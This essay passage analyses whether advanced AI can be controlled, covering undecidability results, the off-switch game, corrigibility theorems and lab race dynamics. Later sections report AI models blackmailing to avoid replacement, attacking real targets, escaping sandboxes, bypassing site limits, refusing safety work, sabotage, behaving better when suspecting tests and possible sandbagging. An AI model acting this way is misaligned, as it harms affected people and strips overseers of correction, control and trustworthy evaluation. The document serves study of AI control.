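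With this T, HaltHarm harms people only if 114 is the sum of three cubes, so a perfect harm-checker could settle that question without finding the numbers. It could also determine whether any other program T stops on an input I. Given HaltHarm(T, I), it would return TRUE if T stops and FALSE if T runs forever. This would solve the halting problem, so a perfect harm-checker can't exist.

The proof is correct, but it concerns a checker that never passes a harmful program and never blocks a harmless one. A more cautious checker could block every program that contains the command HarmHumans(). It would block every version of HaltHarm, including some harmless ones, such as the search for 114 if there is no solution. Alfonseca and colleagues write that in the best case people will face an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", but with a cautious checker all the errors can be false alarms.

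An operating system could also prevent this harm without predicting whether T would stop, by letting HaltHarm start and cutting it off when it reached the second line. Real harm is harder to intercept because it isn't labeled as harm.

### Rice's theorem and the choice of program

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to nearly everything people might want to know about what programs do. He proved that if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property depends on what a program computes and not on how its code is written, then no procedure can determine for every program whether it has that property. For example, no procedure can determine for every program whether it ever prints the letter X. The theorem doesn't cover whether a program has fewer than 100 lines, which anyone can check by counting. The proof again uses a program that first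 runs T and then behaves in a way that has the property.

Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to argue that people may not be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. The theorem rules out a test that can tell, for every possible program, whether it is superintelligent. But people could still give a particular machine work to do and see whether it outperforms them.

A theorem about all programs doesn't automatically apply to a single one, so Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligence can run any program on any input, and that the language it is written in includes the command HarmHumans(). Its input could then describe any program T, so there might be no algorithm that can decide, for every possible input, whether the superintelligence does harm.

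But the assumption doesn't always make the question undecidable. A program that runs any T it receives and then prints "finished" can run every program, but its only effect on the outside world is to print one word. For harm to be undecidable, a machine would also have to do harm after some of its computations, and a machine that has a harmful command available may never use it.

A few weeks after the paper came out, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge published a reply. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the theorem but points out that engineers can study one program at a time and choose which program to build. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, engineers have proved that a particular operating system was correctly implemented. They could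 also design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want it to solve aren't arbitrary.

A recent proof in mathematics shows how people can settle a particular case without a general checker. Mathematicians can write a program that checks one whole number after another and stops only if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is false. Until November 2026, nobody knew whether it would ever stop. Then the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the hypothesis, and two independent groups confirmed the proof, as Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports. The search therefore runs forever, so HaltHarm is harmless when T is that search.

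Even tiny programs can be very hard to check, as Alfonseca and colleagues show with "busy beavers". A busy beaver is a Turing machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among machines with the same number of states that eventually stop. The best five-state machine stops after 47,176,870 steps. One six-state machine takes more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps, too many for anyone to check it by running it. In 2021, about 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. By 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge had settled every five-state case.

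CSER says that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. That is reassuring about ordinary software, but a hostile superintelligence might make the effort. People would then have to refuse to run any code without a proof of safety, and would lose the useful programs they couldn't prove safe. CSER also accepts that complex AI may be unpredictable in practice.

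The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *On Controllability of AI*, grants that designers don't have to deal with an arbitrary AI, such as one sent by aliens, but he estimates a chance of about 91 percent that they will end up with one anyway. He notes that a major AI conference draws about 10,000 people and its safety workshop about 100. If safety researchers are ten times as productive as the others, they do 1,000 / (1,000 + 9,900), or about 9 percent, of the work. He uses that share as the chance that the first AGI will be built with safety in mind from the start.

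That is a rough guess about who will build AGI. It doesn't show that anyone else's program would be impossible to check, because a program written by someone uninterested in safety still isn't a random program. But Yampolskiy is right that the freedom to choose helps designers only if they use it.

### Building from parts that always stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can check every AI and propose building safety in from the start. Engineers would begin with a few components that they had proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety. Every system they built this way would be safe, and there would be infinitely many such systems.

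Melo and colleagues also want AI systems that always stop. A standard neural network does a fixed number of arithmetic operations, so it always stops, and so does a stack of such networks. If the system's input has L bits, a computer could try all 2ᴸ inputs and pass each output to a "judge", a program that approves or rejects it. This makes safety decidable but impractical to check. An input of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, has as many possibilities as the search through 100 parcels, which would take trillions of years.

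A filter takes much less work. The judge checks each of the network's outputs, and the system replaces any that it rejects with a harmless stock reply. As long as the network and the judge always finish running, the filter blocks every output the judge would reject, whatever the network has learned.

The guarantee can fail when a model runs in a loop, as in an AI agent that keeps acting on its own earlier results. The loop may never end, and a series of outputs can do harm even if the judge approves each one separately. For example, someone could order the ingredients of a poison from several shops.

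To make sure the loop ends, Melo and colleagues suggest either a counter that forces a stop or a penalty for running time that eventually outweighs any reward. The penalty works only if the system acts on that comparison, whereas a counter outside the system works whatever the system's goal.

Every real computer has finite memory, so in theory someone could always work out what it will do, but a memory of a million bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, far too many to check. Melo and colleagues therefore want a practical limit, such as 2⁸⁰ steps, which a machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would reach in two weeks.

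They acknowledge that a system that always stops isn't necessarily safe. A program can do harm and then stop. A system can also be safe without ever stopping. A traffic-light controller is supposed to run indefinitely, and engineers can check its few states and the changes between them to prove that it never shows green in both directions.

### Whether proofs survive self-modification

If an AI rewrites itself, a proof about the old version may not apply to the new one. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that this makes lasting proofs of safety impossible for AGI, and that only narrow systems can be certified to stay safe.

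In the paper's notation, each program has a number x, and a rule of change Φ turns program x into its successor, Φ(x). The main theorem is that no procedure can determine, for every x, whether x and its successor are both safe or both unsafe. It applies to any rule of change that meets these conditions:

- How the successor behaves depends only on how the program behaves, not on how its code is written.
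- The rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.
- A program that never gives any answer counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.

The proof applies Rice's theorem to a new property, keeping the same safety status. Under these conditions, whether a program has this property depends only on what it computes, and some programs have it while others don't.

Suppose an AI may replace itself only with a program that comes with a proof of safety. A fixed checker verifies the proof, which must also show that the successor will follow the same rule. If the proof fails, the AI stays as it is. As long as the checker accepts only valid proofs from true assumptions, this rule never turns a safe program into an unsafe one, so the theorem doesn't apply. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that restricting how an AI may change itself can avoid the theorem, but says the AI then loses some capacity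 to improve itself.

The paper also claims that a system can be permanently certified as safe only once its behaviour has stopped changing. This doesn't follow, even for rules that meet all the conditions. Call a program safe if it always gives an answer and the answer is never 10, and let the rule of change add 1 to every answer. A program that always answers 9 is safe, but its successor, which always answers 10, isn't. If a program always answers 11, however, its successors will answer 12, 13, 14 and so on. The behaviour never stops changing, but it is easy to prove that it will always be safe.

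Gumbau Mezquita's own example has a similar problem. In it, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the rule of change removes all its answers except the one to input 0, so no successor is safe. Anyone who knows that a program is safe today therefore knows that the next version won't be. The undecidable question is whether the program is safe today, which the claim about certification takes as already known.

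Under some rules for how a system may change itself, it is undecidable whether the system will still be safe after its next change. For example, a safe program might turn into HaltHarm with a T that nobody understands. People would have to forbid such changes, but that wouldn't necessarily make the system narrow. Gumbau Mezquita counts a system as general only if it can modify itself without restriction, a standard that people don't meet either. An AGI has to learn, but a filter on its outputs can stay the same while the network behind it changes.

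Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AGI can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because the supervisor would have to be just as capable and so just as hard to certify. But a simple program can check a proof it could never have found. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines of code in the proof checker Lean. Checkers certified it within a day, although the mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understood it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

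The paper's result about testing is more worrying for current practice because it applies to developers who rely on tests. A system can fool any verifier that only observes a finite number of its responses by behaving well in exactly those cases. Gumbau Mezquita extends the result to every verifier that finishes its work, since none can observe infinitely many responses. But a verifier can also read the code. For example, a short proof can show that a program that doubles whole numbers gives an even answer for every input.

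Löb's theorem, which is related to Gödel's theorem, implies that a consistent formal system can't in general prove its own soundness (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021, *Impossibility Results in AI*). So an AI replacing its proof checker with another based on the same system couldn't use that system to prove the new checker trustworthy. People could keep the checker fixed, but they would still need a reason from outside the checker to trust it.

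The AI would also have to wait for each check before switching to a new version. If the proofs were too long or too hard to find, the AI might hardly improve. These theorems don't show that people could obtain such proofs for a system as complicated as an AGI.

### Yampolskiy's broader case

For Yampolskiy, undecidability is only one of many reasons to think that people can't fully control advanced AI. He distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond to a passenger who wants it to stop:

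- Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it calculates that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

Yampolskiy's proof against explicit control uses the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has done as it was told. So no AI can obey every order, but only because some orders contradict themselves. A soldier couldn't obey this one from an officer either, and a driver controls a car even though the car can't stop and keep moving at the same time. People might still be able to direct, correct and stop an AI that ignored contradictory orders.

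In a later survey, Yampolskiy and Mario Brcic make much the same concession. They list the uncontrollability of AI as proved only "under degenerate conditions", and note that the proof covers only explicit control and applies equally to humans and even to self-control.

Yampolskiy argues that the other kinds of control force people to trade control for safety. If a car obeys every order, a foolish passenger can cause a crash, and if it overrides foolish orders, the passenger isn't fully in charge. This conflict is real, but it only rules out having complete control and complete safety together. He says that only 100 percent safety is enough when humanity's existence is at stake. That is a judgement about acceptable risk, and people could demand that the risk be extremely low rather than zero.

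He also collects impossibility theorems from other fields and reasons that AI can't be controlled if controlling it requires solving an unsolvable problem. That reasoning is valid, but he would have to show that control does require solving those problems. Arrow's theorem, for example, shows that no voting method that combines people's rankings of the options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. This is a difficulty for an AI that is supposed to satisfy everybody, but switching a machine off doesn't require a perfect voting system.

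A more relevant result is the good regulator theorem, by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, which states that the simplest of the best possible regulators must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy infers that people can't control a superintelligence because they can't model one. But his survey with Brcic points out that a regulator can be good enough without being the best possible. For example, a fence can keep a horse in a field without containing a model of the horse.

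Yampolskiy is right that nobody has proved that people can control a superintelligence, but nobody has proved it impossible either. Combining results about other problems doesn't prove that it is.

### From "no perfect checker" to "no control"

Even a superintelligence couldn't build a checker that correctly decides, for every program, whether it will cause harm, because such a checker is logically impossible. That would make control impossible only if people had to run whatever program they were given and couldn't limit or stop it afterwards, and the halting problem doesn't imply either of these conditions.

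People already run billions of programs without proof that they are safe. As Alfonseca and colleagues point out, nobody has proved that opening an app on a phone won't lead to the launch of nuclear missiles, yet people use their phones every day. They add that the same confidence might not be justified for a superintelligence. That worry is reasonable, because a system that plans better than people might find a rare case that its makers overlooked. How likely that is depends on the system and its safeguards, and can't be worked out from computability theory.

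### What a proof about code can miss

In HaltHarm, harm is a command that anyone can find in the program, but in real life the same output can be harmless or deadly depending on what happens next. Suppose engineers prove that the software in a hospital pump never delivers more than 5 millilitres of a drug an hour. If a nurse loads a solution ten times too strong, the patient gets ten times the intended dose, even though the software does what the engineers proved.

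A correct proof can also prove the wrong statement. When Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Maynard thought it was 98 to 99 percent likely to be correct, but warned that checkers had to make sure it proved the intended hypothesis, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). Two independent tools then confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics for Lean. This check was possible because mathematicians had already agreed on an exact statement. There is no agreed mathematical definition of "harms no one", and Melo and colleagues say the main difficulty with their filter is defining the judge.

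Alfonseca and colleagues end with an old story, retold by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, about a monkey's paw that grants wishes. A father wishes for 200 pounds, and an official brings him that sum as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. A program required to get the father 200 pounds could pass every check of that requirement even if it got the money this way.

People can still prove narrower claims, such as that a program can't send data outside a certain network or that a shutdown command will always cut the system's power. Those proofs would be useful even without a complete definition of harm. But a proof that the shutdown command works doesn't show that people will use it in time, or that the system won't talk them out of using it.

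## Whether a capable system would accept correction

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 1951 radio talk in which Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". This is easier if the machine doesn't resist, but some AI researchers think a capable machine would have a reason to keep the power on, whatever its makers built it to do.

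### Why almost any goal gives a reason to stay on

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008. In outline, it is:

1. A capable system takes whichever action it expects to serve its goal best.
2. It is less likely to achieve almost any goal if someone switches it off first.
3. It can sometimes prevent that at little cost to the goal.
4. So it will sometimes prevent people from switching it off.

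Stuart Russell argues that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, it delivers the coffee 95 percent of the time. If it disables the switch, and doing so adds only a 1 percent risk of a spill, it delivers the coffee 99 percent of the time. A robot designed purely to maximise the chance of delivery would therefore disable the switch.

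The robot in the example has no survival instinct and disables the switch only because a shutdown would interrupt the delivery. So even if a machine has no survival instinct unless someone programs one in, as some people reply, it could still resist being shut down.

Another reply is that designers could give machines small tasks that end soon. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it gains nothing by staying on, but until then it still has a reason to resist being switched off. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, also mentions Bostrom's worry that a machine whose goal is to make exactly a million paperclips might use more and more resources to check its count, because it could never be completely certain the count was right. That problem arises only if the machine tries to make success as likely as possible, rather than stopping once it is, for example,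 99 percent sure.

A robot also has reason to leave its off switch alone if people would notice a disabled switch and scrap the robot. But a machine that complies for this reason may stop once it is capable enough to avoid being noticed, so a weak system's good behaviour is little evidence of how a stronger one would behave.

Gans, an economist, argues that a machine with a dangerous goal might limit its own power. In his model, stronger agents can take everything that weaker ones own. A paperclip-making AI could gain power fastest by switching on another AI that specialises in gaining power. But the specialist would soon become stronger and take everything, so the paperclip-maker never switches it on. The argument depends on the paperclip-maker being unable to upgrade itself directly or to give the specialist the same goal. Gans also accepts that a paperclip-maker would have reason to stop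 people from switching it off, so his argument is about how powerful such a machine would become, not whether it would accept correction.

It is less clear that the first premise describes today's language models. They learn to predict text, and further training rewards good answers and finished tasks. This process doesn't guarantee that a model will pursue one goal in every situation. Omohundro's argument applies to a model only to the extent that the model behaves as if it has a goal, and people have to observe the model to find out how far it does.

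### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a kind of machine that would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the human, U, could be positive or negative. It can:

- act at once, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- defer, by proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

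A rational human who knows U allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Deferring is therefore worth U or 0, whichever is larger. Taking averages over everything the robot thinks possible,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the expected value of deferring, and the right side is the expected value of the better of the other two choices. The inequality holds because max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, so its average can't be smaller than the average of either. If the robot thinks the action could either help or do harm, deferring is strictly better.

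For example, suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10:

| Choice | If the action is good | If the action is harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | +10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot gains 4 by deferring, because the human's decision gives it free information about whether the action is good.

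Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10(1 − e) − 0.4 × 10e = 6 − 10e.

This falls below 2, the value of acting at once, when e is more than 0.4. A robot that expects the human to be wrong more often than that does better by ignoring the switch.

More generally, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, and p is at least one half, it should defer only if the human's error rate, e, is less than 1 − p, the chance that the robot is wrong by its own estimate. A robot that is 99 percent sure will defer only to someone who errs less than 1 percent of the time. So as a robot learns more about what people want, it has less reason to let them correct it.

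This is a problem when the robot is overconfident. Suppose it is 99 percent sure when it should be only 60 percent sure. It expects 9.8 from acting alone and refuses correction, but on average it gets 2. Accepting correction from a human who errs 5 percent of the time would have raised that average to 5.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model the human more realistically, as someone who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. This human allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more erratic choices. If β is 5, the human errs about 45 percent of the time when the action is worth +1 or −1, but only about 12 percent when it is worth +10 or −10. This makes deferring look better for important decisions. However, people can also be badly wrong about important decisions, especially if they don't understand what the machine is proposing.

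In some cases the robot should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off. A machine far more capable than people might conclude that it shouldn't defer to adults either.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot uncertain about everything. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to defer but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

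The result also assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

The game's most important assumption is that the robot is trying to do what is good for the human. Gans points out that this removes the conflict of interest that makes control difficult. A paperclip-maker learns nothing about how to make paperclips from a human's decision to switch it off. The game describes a kind of machine that would accept correction, but people would still have to work out how to build one.

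### Designing an agent for shutdown

Designers might instead keep the machine's goal but add to it, so that the machine accepts shutdown and otherwise behaves as before. Nate Soares and colleagues studied this approach in *Corrigibility* (2015). A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best that Soares's group could do was make the agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

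An agent gains nothing by deferring to a human if it learns nothing from the human's choice. Suppose the agent believes the human is as likely to block a good action as a bad one. If the human allows the action with probability q, deferring is worth q × E[U]. That lies between 0, the value of switching itself off, and E[U], the value of acting at once, so deferring is never better than the better of those two choices. In the example above, deferring to a coin toss is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, while acting at once is worth 2.

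Designers could make the agent indifferent to shutdown by giving it a reward for being off that exactly equals what it would expect to gain by continuing to run. But if the reward is slightly too small, the agent has a reason to prevent shutdown, and if it is slightly too large, the agent has a reason to cause it. Even if the reward is exactly right, the agent has no reason to repair a broken off switch or to build one into its successor.

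The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems about this difficulty in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). They show that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent their off switch from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed, even when they must give up other things they value. The more an agent values the distant future, the more it will give up.

One of these conditions is that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that of any two outcomes, it either prefers one or values both exactly equally. Suppose an agent values these outcomes equally:

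- It makes 10 paperclips, and someone switches it off after an hour.
- It makes 20 paperclips, and someone switches it off after two hours.

If the early shutdown came with 11 paperclips instead of 10, the agent would have a reason to get itself switched off early. If it came with only 9, the agent would have a reason to stay on. The agent is neutral about when it is shut down only if the numbers balance exactly, which they almost never will.

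Thornley proposes giving up completeness. People sometimes have no preference between very different options, such as a career in law and a career in music. They don't value the two equally, because a slightly higher salary in law wouldn't settle the matter. Thornley suggests training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they shut down at the same time.

Suppose the paperclip agent has a 90 percent chance of being shut down after one hour rather than two. It could cut this to 10 percent by interfering with the switch, but the time this takes means it would make one fewer paperclip. An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips would interfere, because it expects 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 19 = 18 paperclips if it does and 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 if it doesn't. Thornley's agent compares only outcomes in which it is shut down at the same time. Interfering gives it 9 paperclips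 instead of 10 if it is shut down after one hour, and 19 instead of 20 if it is shut down after two, so it leaves the switch alone.

However, the proposal relies on interference always having some downside for the agent, which would otherwise have no reason to avoid it. It also requires a way to train these preferences into a capable system and keep them there. Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents to behave like this in small simulated worlds, but such agents are far easier to handle than a language model that works for hours on a real computer.

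The theorems show which assumptions about rational agents designers would have to give up to build an agent that accepts shutdown. They don't rule out such an agent.

### What models have done

In 2025 Anthropic tested how its model Claude Opus 4 would react to being replaced. The model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails suggesting that it would soon go offline and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair, according to Quartz's *Anthropic's AI model could resort to blackmail*. Anthropic had designed the scenario to let the model choose only between blackmail and accepting its replacement. The test therefore showed that the model could resist shutdown, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

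According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic says its models stopped blackmailing people in such tests from Claude Haiku 4.5 onward. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, describes experiments in which leading models sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues reported a more reassuring result in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (April 2026). They tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, though two Claude models often refused to do the work. Refusal threatens control much less than sabotage does, because people can see it and respond.

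A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 the task of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to attack a real software project unrelated to the task. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

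UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately made the conditions permissive, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. The case shows what the model would do with few outside limits, not what it does for ordinary customers.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, later replayed the situation with every action simulated. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. When asked directly, the model said more often that an attack would harm a real person as they added more evidence. But when it returned to the task, it continued the attack in every run. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

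Of the results here, those three runs come closest to a direct refusal of correction. But the instruction was in the model's notes, and a direct order from a user might have had more effect.

When Anthropic replayed the test from one point, Mythos 5 started the attack 83 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

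Järviniemi and colleagues think the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that would let it finish the task. The model often gave bad reasons for believing that its target was simulated, but they recorded no clearly bad reasons for believing that it was real. They admit that their evidence about the cause is indirect, since they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

If they are right, the behaviour partly supports Omohundro's argument. The model didn't need a survival instinct to ignore a limit that blocked its goal, and an off switch can block a goal in the same way. But the gap between the model's answers and its actions is a problem for the argument's first premise. A system with one consistent goal might lie about it, but Järviniemi and colleagues suggest instead that training affected the model's answers more than its actions, which would produce the same gap without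 any plan to deceive.

In October, Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, and that Anthropic described most of the behaviour as persistence. When a model couldn't finish a task as instructed, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping.

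Some cases look more like mistakes than resistance. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before submitting forms, but it submitted several because it expected another confirmation page. The same model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide while working on example tasks. Anthropic thinks the model was making up sample content and not trying to deceive anyone.

The police system marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic didn't discover the tip for more than two months. People can't use an off switch to stop an action they haven't noticed. Anthropic considered the overall effects minimal, but cut off live internet access for all its internal tests.

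In an earlier, more encouraging incident, an unreleased Anthropic model stopped its attack unprompted when it identified the target as a real organisation, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*.

Two other tests used newer models. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity tasks and recorded how often each one tried to attack someone outside the task. Anthropic put models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off area of a computer that is supposed to contain a program. Most of the tasks could be solved only by going outside the sandbox, so a model that respected the limit would usually fail. Help Net Security reported the results.

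| Claude model | Tried to attack an outsider | Went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | Not included | 3.1% |

The rate fell from 39 to 3.1 percent in only a few months. However, while Mythos 5.1 almost never attacked outsiders, it left the sandbox in about a fifth of scenarios, so a model that stays within one kind of limit may not stay within another.

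The reason a model holds back from an attack matters as well as how often it attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-6 Astra tried in 32 percent of runs and mostly cited harm or the limits of its task when it held back. A model that stops only because it can't continue may become more dangerous as it becomes more capable, even if it never attacks now.

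Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, argue for testing directly whether agents obey orders to stop, because a model that generally behaves well can still carry on after such an order.

### Awareness of being tested

Newer models may be more willing to respect limits, or they may be better at recognising tests. Suppose a model suspects a test in a fraction a of the scenarios and always behaves well in those, while in the rest it breaks the rules at a rate r. The rate that testers observe is then

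(1 − a) × r.

Suppose a model resists correction 40 percent of the time when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 2.5 percent of scenarios, testers will see it resist in 39 percent of all scenarios. If it suspects a test in 92 percent, they will see it resist in only about 3 percent, even though its behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

These numbers only illustrate the problem, and nobody knows how much of the actual fall it could explain. But Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the models' behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

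Järviniemi and colleagues found the same pattern. In just 2 percent of runs on their simulated tasks, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that someone was testing its alignment. Later Claude models behaved much better, but they also raised this possibility far more often, so the researchers can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment.

A model that behaves better when it notices a test isn't necessarily trying to deceive anyone. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, said that it would "generally behave unusually well" after noticing that it was being tested. According to *Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Anthropic's Coding Legacy*, one possible reason is that noticing a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. Even if so, the model may not get the same reminder during real work.

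Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that decides nothing in a scenario is real may treat an attack as a harmless part of the exercise. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 percent of the simulated runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32 percent attack rate may not reflect what it would do on the real internet. But a model that breaks rules only when it believes it is in a simulation is still dangerous if it can be wrong about that, as Mythos 5 was in July when it treated a real person as simulated.

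Testers can make scenarios more realistic. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic has built some scenarios from records of real internal work, but says in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, so that its developers release it or watch it less closely.

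People can also monitor models during real work, when there is no test to recognise. A common method is to have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning. But UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this possible are weakening. Bad reasoning of the kind Mythos 5 produced is a particular problem because a monitor that accepts the model's account of its actions may not detect anything wrong.

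Since July, UK AISI has strengthened the security and monitoring of its tests. It now says a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

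## Whether people can direct the development as a whole

A laboratory that can monitor and stop its own AI systems still has no say over what other laboratories build, or how soon. Directing the development of AGI involves three kinds of control:

- An operator, such as a company, can control its own AI systems.
- A society controls the operators if its laws and institutions can make them change or stop what they are doing.
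- People control the pace of research if together they can decide how fast it goes, and whether it continues at all.

Each kind of control can exist without the others. A criminal gang may have complete control over a hacking program that no police force can trace. In 2019, aviation authorities around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes in which pilots failed to overcome the plane's automatic controls. Society was able to control the airlines' use of an aircraft that the pilots hadn't been able to control. Two rival states could freeze the training of more capable AI models while existing models kept ignoring instructions and companies used them to cheat their customers.

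Controlling the systems and their operators isn't enough to control the pace of development. Even if every laboratory had obedient systems and followed every law, the laboratories could still be moving faster than any of them wants.

### Deciding not to build it

Chalmers predicts superintelligence only "absent defeaters", meaning if nothing prevents it. He says defeaters could be situational, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage, or motivational, where people don't want to build the machine or they stop others from building it. He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, though he finds it far from obvious that there will be any.

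Such a decision would have to last, and Chalmers doubts that legal, financial or military prevention could succeed indefinitely. If there is a 2 percent chance each year that somebody breaks a ban, the chance that it lasts 50 years is about 36 percent (0.98⁵⁰). A ban that eventually failed could still be worthwhile if people used the time to learn how to control artificial general intelligence.

### Why competitors might not stop

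Chalmers once discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. The consensus was that the US government wouldn't try to prevent human-level AI, because that would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. The general argument is:

1. Whoever builds AGI first can expect a large gain in money or military power.
2. A company or state that stops alone gives up that gain and doesn't prevent others from building AGI.
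3. No competitor can count on the others to stop.
4. So they all keep going, even if they would all prefer that everyone stopped.

The expected gain is very large. Aguirre points out that AGI could replace workers one for one, and that labour costs are a substantial part of a world economy worth about $100 trillion a year.

Game theorists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies can each pause or race, and the numbers show how good the result is for the first company:

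| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| The company races | 4 | 1 |

The company gets one point more by racing, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 point each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused.

AI companies described their position in similar terms in 2026. In a June post, quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*, Anthropic wrote that slowing down would probably be good, but could leave everyone less safe if it let "the least cautious actors catch up". Anthropic also said, as quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree to it. OpenAI called the same month for an international organisation that could slow development when necessary,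 according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* points out that they didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the industry's view is that no single laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

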